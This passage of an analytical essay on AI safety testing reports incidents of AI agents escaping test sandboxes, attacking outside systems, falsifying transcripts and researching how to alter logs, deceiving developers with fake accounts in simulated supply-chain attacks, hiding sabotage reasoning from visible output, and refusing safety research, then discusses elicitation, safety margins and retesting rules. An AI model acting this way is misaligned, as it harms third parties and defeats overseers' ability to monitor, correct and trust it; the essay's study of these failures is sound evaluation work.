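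Similar conditions could arise after release. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison quotes, suggests imagining email or shared documents in place of the package server, and people's personal assistants in place of the sandboxed agents. Harmful instructions could then spread from one assistant to another. This is conjecture, but the shared channels it requires already exist.

### How the failures came to light

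People noticed these failures, stopped the agents and changed how they ran their tests, though how long they took to notice varied widely. Nobody lost the ability to intervene, which is relevant to any claim that the first serious failure must also be the last.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the tester or developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July |
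| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | Anthropic, in old records | 24 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in old records | August |
| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | AISI's security team | 28 July |

Only AISI caught its agents while the tests were still running, and it stopped them within about an hour of the alert. That alert came from general network monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the agents. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In both the Anthropic and the Medicare cases, the developer found the breach because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look.

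That makes it hard to say what share of such failures people catch. We only know about the ones somebody noticed, and a more skilful agent might leave fewer traces. Some of the agents at OpenAI researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Those attempts targeted the automatic scorer, and OpenAI says they did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw.

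Fixing the first fault found may not be enough. OpenAI sensibly repaired the package server on 5 and 6 July, but the same model still had the same impossible tasks and could look for a similar route. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week. The later response went further by stopping the model itself. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity at Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

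## Does good behaviour in tests carry over when tools and access are added?

AI researchers distinguish a system's ability from its propensity, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Employees who know the payroll password can raise everyone's salary, but most never do. Companies test AI models for ability, such as whether a model could write an attack program, and for propensity, such as whether it flatters users, refuses dangerous requests and stays within its instructions.

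Later grants of tools or access can make a model's tested behaviour a poor guide to what it will do, even if its abilities stay far below any danger threshold. In a chat window, a model may always advise staff to ask a colleague before deleting customer records. With a database login and a deadline, the same model may delete every record that looks like a duplicate. Deleting records takes almost no skill, so a test of dangerous abilities would not have revealed this risk.

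Propensity is also harder to extrapolate than capability. Let $q(m, A)$ be the share of tasks in which the system does something it shouldn't. Extra affordances can't lower effective capability $C(m, A)$, but they can raise or lower $q$. A browser may lead an agent to stray from its task, or give it a legitimate way to finish a job on which it would otherwise have cheated. So good behaviour at one level of access doesn't guarantee good behaviour with wider or narrower access.

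### Six models in four set-ups

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras ran six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. He registered his main hypotheses before collecting the data.

One benchmark asks about short passages in which a stereotype suggests an answer that the text may not support. Another covers popular misconceptions. A third mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, to test whether the model refuses the dangerous ones and answers the rest. The last measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by having a user state a strong opinion and then ask for the model's view.

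The first scaffold was ReAct, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search limited to the prompt. In the second, a copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the model could then revise it. The third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate "worker" calls and combined the results.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic scaffold. Both drops were within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. With map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, which is about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

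These averages conceal large differences between models. Here is how often five of them resisted sycophancy.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The pooled change of only 0.4 points would have badly misled anyone deploying either Opus or Llama. Individual answers changed even more than the scores did. On a control set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce switched 30.9% of the answers between right and wrong, yet the overall score fell by less than a point.

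### How much of the change was in the questions?

Much of the map-reduce effect came from question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a model split a question up, it usually left out the answer options. The workers then answered an open question, and the final call had to fit their replies to options they had never seen. Gringras monitored 423 worker calls and found option markers in only eight. (Some of the underlying questions had no options to lose.)

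He then put the options back into every worker's prompt, for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Four of the five models he tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. The repaired prompts also told workers to consider the options, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the loss came from the change in format.

A separate comparison used 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, without splitting them up. With open-ended questions, the score for resistance to sycophancy was 19.6 points higher and the bias score was 4.8 points higher, but the general knowledge score was 9.2 points lower. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the marking. Changing the question format and the marking together moved some scores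 more than any scaffold moved the average.

Format can't explain everything, because the benchmark of dangerous and harmless requests was open-ended throughout. Its overall score rose under map-reduce because models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of the unsafe ones, compared with 94.4% when used directly. For dangerous uses, this fall matters more than the headline 7.3 points. It may have happened because splitting up a request hides its purpose, though that is a guess. The GTG-1002 attackers deliberately hid their purpose from Claude in this way.

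The wording inside a scaffold also had large effects. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. A strict instruction to look for bias reduced accuracy on the bias benchmark in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. Most of the loss came on questions that the passage did answer, where some models too often replied that the answer could not be determined. A firm could cause a similar drop by editing one sentence of its scaffold, and might not think of the edit as a change to the system.

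None of these benchmarks tests catastrophic behaviour, and Gringras didn't test hacking, weapons or deception. He calls the four properties proxies, and a model that agrees with a user's politics may be no more likely to sabotage a power grid. The scaffolds also had no web access or accounts, so the study can't show what happens when a model wrapped in software reaches real systems. The results also need caution because he built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

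His practical conclusion, that people should test each configuration they mean to use, still seems right. If fairly mild scaffolds can lower one model's score by 17 points and raise another's by 19 on the same questions, there is little reason to expect a rarer and more serious behaviour to stay the same.

### From answering to acting

Agents can do harm by acting, so a chat test may miss the behaviour that matters most. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned to exploit flaws in its scoring goes on to misbehave in unrelated ways. As Gringras summarises their result, safety training with human feedback failed to prevent this when models moved from chat to agentic settings. A developer who tested these models only in chat could have concluded that the training had worked. But the study concerns models with a known problem, and we can't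 infer from it how often an ordinary model behaves well in chat and badly as an agent.

Other results that Gringras cites support the same conclusion less directly. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on 2,000 agent tasks, and none scored above 60% for safety. Andriushchenko and colleagues found leading models unexpectedly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents. But a poor score as an agent shows a drop only if the same model did better on matching requests in chat. Scaffolds can also make systems safer. Rosser and Foerster used an automatic search to design multi-agent scaffolds for safety and reported a 79.4% improvement.

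Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview is closer to a real grant of access. The company ran a 24-hour alignment review of the model before its staff began using it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's later admission that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use after the review. Anthropic had worried about long runs on a network, which are hard to examine in a day.

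This could have happened without any change in the model's tendencies. If a behaviour turns up in one session in 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions will miss it with probability

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90,$$

while 100,000 sessions of ordinary use will produce about ten cases. The test would then have been right about the rate and simply too small. Or the longer runs may have created situations that never arose in the review, in which case more sessions of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A developer would want to know which it was before deciding how to improve the test.

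### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. This is much nearer to catastrophic behaviour than sycophancy is. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. All the targets were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers.

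Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model proposed the attack after the testers gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. The summary probably made the permitted route look hopeless. AISI later tightened the instructions to limit the task to named parts of the local environment, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

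The percentages mix propensity with ability, since

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempted}).$$

If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts, Sol would complete an attack in 6% of runs despite being just as inclined to try. AISI said Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the completion figures alone don't show how much more inclined Astra was to attack.

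In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. In tests of browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls.

Both sets of results could be accurate. Most coding tasks have a legitimate solution, so breaking the rules seldom helps, whereas AISI's exercise was difficult, involved hacking from the start and ran without classifiers. A model may behave better than its predecessor on ordinary work and worse when an attack looks like the only way to succeed. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a favourable result, but even if its result is accurate, a customer can infer very little from half as many flags in one setting about how the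 model will behave in the other.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person who read the request might well have refused it. An operator who later replaces that person with an automated reply gives the model more autonomy, and on this evidence that could lead the model to carry out an attack after asking for permission.

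The experiment still doesn't measure the effect of such a grant, because AISI compared different models and the published percentages don't show how one model behaves with and without access to the simulated internet. A version with a real approver, or with narrower access, would show more about how behaviour changes when an operator loosens control.

Astra may have behaved differently in the simulation because it noticed signs that the environment was artificial. The 29.2% may be too high for the real world if Astra thought that nobody could get hurt, or too low if it thought that testers were watching. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI's July runs on the live internet make that possibility harder to dismiss, though the agents in those runs came from other models and may not have known that their targets were real.

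### When a model recognises the test

A test of ability suffers if a model holds back, but a test of propensity depends on the model treating the test as it would treat real work. The effect of recognition is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a task is real, the testers will observe

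$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 1\%.$$

In use, with nothing to recognise, the rate would be five times as high.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company, where the models could sabotage safety research. They also examined how well the models could distinguish these scenarios from real deployment, and how inclined the models were to try. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused safety-related work. The test can't show how a model would have done work that it refused.

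AISI also lists test recognition as an important limitation of its later sabotage evaluations, because models that know they are being evaluated may change their behaviour. In some scenarios, the record of earlier work already contained reasoning about sabotage, and the testers watched whether the model would continue. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning discussed sabotage while its visible output presented the work as harmless, so a tester who read only the output would have missed most of these cases. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8%. AISI doesn't know the cause. Because these cases began from a history of misconduct, they don't show how often Mythos Preview would begin sabotage by itself.

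Tools can help a model work out where it is. In April 2026, AISI ran an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and took steps to hide what the platform was. The agent still named the organisation, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Adding tools to a test makes it more like later use, but also gives the model more places to look for evidence that it is being tested.

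Models also mistake real systems for tests. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation when it was on the open internet. An agent that is careful with real people but careless in exercises becomes dangerous if it mistakes a company's network for an exercise, so behaving differently in tests can lead to harm even when the model doesn't intend to deceive the testers.

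### Power without more intelligence

Another argument is that good behaviour would be weak evidence even in a well-made test, because the system has so little to gain by behaving badly. *A Closer Look at Before and After* illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob, who is made dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. The trial shows little, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job. The piece supplements *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody yet knows how to build a superhuman AI without it killing everyone. Yudkowsky also makes the point with money, saying that a person you can trust with ten dollars may not be one you can trust with a billion.

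Neither story requires the person to become cleverer. Bob is as intelligent as before on the day he takes command of the army, just as a model's weights stay the same when it is given new tools. The stories therefore fit a later grant of tools or access better than the arrival of a superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mainly have in mind.

A simple model shows why small temptations reveal so little. Say a person can get away with theft with probability $p$, gains $G$ if so and loses $L$ if caught, and puts a value $h$ on being honest. They steal if

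$$pG - (1-p)L > h.$$

With ten dollars at stake and a job to lose, the left side is negative, so even someone with $h = 0$ gives the money back. Returning it therefore doesn't show whether the person is honest or is waiting for a larger sum. Only a very large $h$ prevents the theft when the sum is a billion dollars and the chance of being caught is small.

The test would distinguish honest candidates from thieves if thieves sometimes kept the ten dollars. Suppose one candidate in ten is a thief. If thieves always return the money, the chance that a candidate is a thief is still 10% after a thousand clean tests. If they instead keep it one time in ten, they pass 20 tests with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, and the chance that a candidate who passes is a thief falls to about 1.3%. So the strength of the analogy depends on how reliably a badly disposed system would behave well when little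 was at stake. To do so reliably, the system would need an aim that persists from one session to the next, a fairly accurate view of which opportunities are real, and enough self-control to pass up poor ones.

Present models don't seem disciplined enough to behave well in tests while waiting for a better chance to misbehave. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests tried to get round the rules, sometimes by doing things the rules explicitly forbade. Astra asked permission for its attacks, which a model hiding its intentions would be unlikely to do. When models misbehave this readily to raise a test score, testers learn something useful about them.

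A model that waited for a better opportunity would leave no such evidence, and its results would look like those of a well-behaved model. AISI acknowledges that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch this. Finding no confirmed sabotage in four models is therefore reassuring mainly to the extent that one already thinks those models are unable to wait for such an opportunity.

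Behaviour can also fail to carry over even when the model isn't acting strategically. Bob may sincerely intend to be a fair ruler and find that power changes him. A machine without intentions can also fail in conditions that its tests didn't reproduce. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes how NASA's Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not have reproduced those months exactly. A model with a company login may likewise meet situations that no test contained, and may behave in ways the testers never saw.

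I expect unplanned failures like these to show up at small scale as well as large, so people may be able to find them by widening the tests. A strategic system, by contrast, would behave worst where the stakes were highest. A developer who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell which of these risks remains.

One remedy is to offer the model a fake opportunity and see whether it takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI weak enough to be fooled differs from the stronger one that will later face a real option, and that being told you have a weapon differs from building one yourself and understanding it in detail. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore argues that any lesson from the weaker AI rests on an untested theory of how minds change. The first half of the objection mostly doesn't apply to a later grant, because the testers have the same model that will receive the access. They still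 have to convince it that the opportunity is real. This seems feasible for a company login, since they can copy a real office network, fill it with plausible files and leave a password where the model can find it, but nobody knows how to convincingly fake a chance to take over a country.

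## Can a test allow in advance for tools that come later?

Testers can't try a tool that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can prepare for later tools by testing with the strongest ones available now, by acting while the result is well below the danger threshold, or by forecasting how much future tools will add to the model's abilities. These methods work best together, because how far below the threshold the developer should act depends on how thorough the test was and how fast tools are improving.

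### Testing with the strongest tools available now

For thorough elicitation, testers start with a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. They fine-tune it to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they can build or obtain. They then run it on practice tasks and read the records of its failures.

Some failures have little to do with ability. The harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Testers fix these faults and run the tasks again. Other failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Testers try to reduce these too, but eventually have to accept those that remain.

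The final score comes from separate tasks that the testers didn't practise on. If the model fails one of these in a way that is easy to fix, the testers can fix the problem and rerun the task, or do the failed step themselves and let the model continue. They do this because a customer could probably make the same fix later. A second team can then try to beat the score, and if it succeeds easily, the first team stopped too soon.

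The method assumes that testers can tell which failures are fixable and that outside developers won't be much better at fixing them. The second assumption is doubtful for a popular model, since a small team with a few weeks is competing with thousands of developers who may work on it for years. The method also can't cover a tool that nobody has invented.

### What a failed test can support

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what a developer has to assume when it treats a failed test as evidence of safety. (They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.) Testers list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. For an existing model, this conclusion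 needs three assumptions:

- The testers have considered every relevant route to harm.
- Success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one.
- The testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

A tool added later can undermine a test's conclusions. Suppose testers use a proxy task, writing a program that exploits a known software flaw, and the model fails. If a customer later connects the model to a library of ready-made attack programs, it no longer needs that skill to carry out an attack, though it would still fail the proxy task. A connection to a payment system might allow a kind of harm that nobody had considered, and a better scaffold might reveal some ability that the testers had missed.

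Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They want development to halt if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate. This rule is demanding because they think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. Even without the halt, a published list of assumptions would help when a model is later granted new tools or access. If a developer had stated that its result assumed no access to attack software, anyone proposing to add such software could see that the result would no longer apply.

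Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, much as Sharkey and colleagues did, that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper ones. A test can prove that the model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to, because other attempts might succeed where the tested ones failed.

If a model fails in all of 100 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate in that set-up is below about 3%. However many more runs they do, this upper bound won't apply to a set-up with a different tool.

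### How far strong elicitation can go

A more limited bound may be good enough for some decisions. If a developer serves a model through its own programming interface, it mainly needs to know what customers could do with it over the next few months. Testers can give themselves advantages that those customers lack, including a version without refusals and the ability to fine-tune. Write $m^{+}$ for the fine-tuned model. The developer then relies on

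$$C(m, A_{\text{later}}) \leq C(m^{+}, A_{\text{test}}) < T.$$

The test supports the claim that the fine-tuned model is below the danger threshold. Extending that result to customers who get newer tools assumes that the testers' fine-tuning improved the model more than those tools will. This assumption may be reasonable for a few months, but it becomes less so as tools improve.

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They think a developer may be able to justify assuming that testing has drawn out the model's abilities well enough to assess misuse, if testers have these advantages and the public has only monitored access. They don't extend this to harm from a system acting autonomously, because testers would have to find something close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform or find a method that no human would think of.

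Missing access is a particularly weak basis for such a bound. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) discusses arguments that a system is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Its trivial example of inability is that GPT-2, an early language model, can't process audio. Even that depends on tools, since a transcription program could give GPT-2 the words as text. The paper warns that such arguments become harder to make as systems grow more autonomous, because a system may gain affordances that its deployer never intended to give it. OpenAI's agents gained such an affordance when they reached the internet through the package server.

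### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried an unusually strong form of elicitation before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch.

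The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

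The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average. Its hacking scores hardly changed. It failed every simulated network exercise unless testers gave it hints, though o3 failed them too. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below High in both domains.

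This is much better evidence than a test of the released version, which would have refused many of the biology questions. It is weaker evidence about later scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited. Most of the hacking failures came from general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output and abandoning promising approaches too early. A better scaffold can sometimes fix such faults, as Turtayev and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

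But the faults may be hard to repair in this model, since they survived training on similar tasks. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model choose among several actions at each step, and training it on successful runs by a stronger model. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated that to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once by repetition alone, the model would need about 367 attempts at each. As with the agents that Wei and colleagues tested, that many attempts are more feasible on a private copy of a program than against a live system.

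OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent as close to the High threshold in biology, so a model that roughly matches o3 is not far below it. New tools would not necessarily carry gpt-oss over the threshold, because the test already included a browser and training in how to use it. But Wallace and colleagues don't say how far below High the model needed to be to allow for tools that didn't exist yet.

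### Leaving a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers leave a safety margin by taking protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level. To decide how early to act, a developer needs to measure the model's capability, the danger threshold and the effect of likely enhancements on the same scale.

Suppose the scale is effective compute, meaning the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to perform equally well. Let the danger threshold be at $E_T$ and the tested model at a quarter of that. The margin is

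$$\frac{E_T}{E_T/4} = 4.$$

Now someone builds a scaffold worth five times the training compute. The model moves to

$$5 \times \frac{E_T}{4} = 1.25\,E_T,$$

which is 25% above the threshold, although nobody has retrained it. To stay below the threshold after this enhancement, the model would have had to test below a fifth of $E_T$.

Smaller enhancements can together have the same effect. Two enhancements that are each worth 2.5 times the compute give a factor of 6.25 if they multiply, which exceeds the margin. If they overlap and the second contributes only the square root of its usual factor, the total is $2.5 \times \sqrt{2.5} \approx 3.95$ and the model stays just below the threshold. The developer therefore needs to know how enhancements combine, but there is very little data on this.

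Developers rarely know where a danger threshold lies in units of compute, so they may build the margin into the scoring instead. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if it passed at least half the tasks. A model with a 10% success rate needs about 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule therefore makes some allowance for a later scaffold that reruns failed tasks, but none for tasks on which the model scores zero because it lacks a tool.

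Outsiders may also be unable to tell what a margin covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 25% for its description of how it takes later enhancements into account. The reviewers thought the company's "safety buffer" probably covered such enhancements, but wanted to know which ones it had considered and what forecasts supported the buffer's size. They were particularly concerned about reasoning models, because users can often improve these just by paying for more computation.

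### When a tool supplies one missing step

A single multiplier works badly for a tool that makes a task possible for the first time. Suppose an attack has six steps. The model does five of them correctly 80% of the time each, but the sixth requires a network connection, which it doesn't have. Its chance of completing the attack is

$$0.8^5 \times 0 = 0.$$

A larger model that did the first five steps perfectly would also score zero, because the sixth step requires a network connection. If someone connects the original model to the network and it always manages the sixth step, its chance of completing the task rises to $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. No amount of extra training compute could have produced that increase without the connection, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite for this task. The same connection may not help at all with writing a poem.

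This is why Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agent tasks. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, illustrates the problem by comparing GPT-4 with internet access to a then-hypothetical GPT-6 without it. GPT-6 would probably struggle to do better than GPT-4 on tasks that require taking actions online. A fourfold or even four-hundredfold margin gives no protection against this kind of gain.

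Testers can sometimes allow for a later tool by doing the missing step for the model and measuring how well it does the rest. In the example, they would find that it completes the other five steps about a third of the time. The developer would then know that the model lacks only the network connection to carry out the attack, and could control that grant especially carefully. But testers have to guess which steps a future tool might supply, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of steps. With six steps, there are 62 ways to supply some but not all of them.

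### Forecasting later gains

Where a multiplier makes sense, a developer still has to choose its size. In a March 2024 forecast for SaferAI, an organisation working on quantitative risk assessments of advanced models, Lifland and colleagues estimated how fast the combined gain from enhancements had been growing. They described the forecast as context for future experiments, not as finished work.

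They began with published compute-equivalent gains, many of them from Davidson and colleagues, and used their judgement to adjust each one to an "average task". For example, WebGPT's browser seemed to improve question answering about as much as 20 times the compute would. They guessed that it helped with about two-fifths of the tasks they cared about, so they counted it as 8 times.

They then had to combine the enhancements. Within each type, they guessed how much each new technique would add to the earlier ones. Few-shot prompting (giving the model solved examples) counted as 26 and chain-of-thought prompting as 3, but they expected the two to overlap and so used only the square root of the 3, which gives $26 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 45$. To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest, $G_0$ to $G_4$, and calculated

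$$G = G_0 \times G_1^{k} \times G_2^{k^2} \times G_3^{k^3} \times G_4^{k^4}.$$

The constant $k$ sets how well different types of gain combine. At $k = 1$ the gains multiply fully, and at $k = 0$ only the largest gain counts. They chose 0.6, plotted the total gain by date and found that it had grown about tenfold a year.

That rate depends heavily on $k$, as this table shows. The last column gives the time a fourfold margin would last at each rate.

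| Constant $k$ | Growth per year | Fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 12 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 7 months |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 4.5 months |

The implied totals vary even more. The formula, applied to their figures for late 2023, gives a combined gain of about 1,200 with $k = 0.3$, about 45,000 with $k = 0.6$ and over two million with $k = 0.8$. Most of the total comes from techniques that involve further training. With $k = 0.6$, prompting and scaffolding alone give about 440, so the forecast probably overstates what a later grant can add to a model whose weights stay fixed.

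Lifland and colleagues list many weaknesses in their own forecast. Like Davidson and colleagues, they relied on published results that may overstate each technique's benefit. Later techniques often use more computing power, so part of the trend reflects higher spending. On the other hand, the forecast leaves out enhancements that nobody has measured in this way, including many they may not have found. They guessed that these biases would roughly cancel out, but had no experiments to support this and asked readers not to take the rate too seriously.

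They had expected LATS, the agent scaffold from Davidson and colleagues' review, to make the simpler ReAct loop redundant, but a result on one question-answering benchmark contradicted this. ReAct improved performance about as much as using 4 times the compute would, and LATS about as much as 400 times. Full multiplication would give 1,600 times for the two together, and the measured figure was about 1,800. This suggests that a higher $k$ is sometimes right, though it is only one comparison, on a benchmark that may favour scaffolds.

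It is unclear whether anyone has since compared the forecast with what happened. Eli Lifland, in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, separately estimates software progress at about 6.3 times a year. If that figure includes enhancements, they can't have contributed a factor of ten by themselves, but both figures are rough estimates. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a method for forecasting the best agent performance at a given date. That can't settle the question either, because the best agent usually runs on a new model.

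A proper check would take a model from 2023, add the best scaffolds of each later year and repeat the same tests. Lifland and colleagues recommended similar experiments that keep the base model fixed. They also suggested measuring performance on tasks relevant to dangerous abilities, without converting it into an equivalent amount of compute.

### Served models and released weights

When a developer serves a model itself, the margin has to cover only the time until the next test and the time the developer needs to act on the result. If enhancements multiply effective compute by ten each year, the margin needed for $t$ years is $10^t$, or about 1.8 for three months and 3.2 for six. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can block risky enhancements.

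Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, so the margin has to last as long as people keep building tools. At the same rate, five years of tool-building would require a margin of 100,000. No finite margin would be enough if that growth never slowed.

It probably would slow, because a fixed model can only do so much. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps the gain there at less than 10,000. If a model gained a factor of ten in the first year and the gain on a logarithmic scale then halved every year, the total would approach

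$$10^{1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots} = 10^2 = 100.$$

For a model whose weights have been released, this eventual ceiling matters more than the yearly rate. But nobody seems to have measured it for a current model, and a tool that supplies a missing step could still make the calculation wrong.

If a model's weights are stolen, a margin that the developer chose to last six months has to last indefinitely, so a small margin is safe only if the weights are secure.

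OpenAI could do little after releasing gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to how much the model would add to what attackers could already get elsewhere. On most of the biology tests, another public model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This comparison is useful, but Wallace and colleagues point out that it can justify a series of releases that together cross a threshold. If each release is 20% ahead of the last in effective compute, eight releases use up a fourfold margin.

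They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and suggest research into weights that resist harmful fine-tuning. Such weights wouldn't stop anyone from connecting an unmodified model to new tools. They also recommend investing in making society more resilient, for example to biological threats. Better defences would raise the capability level at which severe harm becomes possible, which could restore some of the margin even after the weights are public.

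## When must a model be tested again?

A safety margin has to last until the next test, so a developer needs a rule for when that test is due. Company policies and laws require new assessments mainly when someone has changed the model's weights, a developer has used more computing power to train it, a set time has passed, or the model has gained new affordances, such as tools or access. A later grant of tools or access doesn't change the weights or add training compute, though a scheduled test may happen to follow it. Only a rule about affordances requires a test because of the grant, and it helps only if it binds whoever makes the grant.

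### Rules about weights, compute and time

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies set out when and how often they will evaluate a model, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment. The earliest policies relied heavily on increases in compute to decide when to test. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first version of OpenAI's framework, which called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to allow for better fine-tuning and tools.

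Critics argued about how much compute could increase before a model had to be tested again. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favored OpenAI's limit, which was smaller than Anthropic's, because the ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A change in risk could therefore plausibly occur within a threefold increase, before Anthropic's rule required a test.

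Neither compute rule requires a new test when a model is later given tools or access, because both rules count only training. If a developer scaled up training fivefold, it would have to test twice along the way under OpenAI's rule and once under Anthropic's. If someone instead built a scaffold that improved performance by the same amount, neither rule would require a test. Anthropic's three-month rule would have covered the scaffold, but the test could have come up to three months late.

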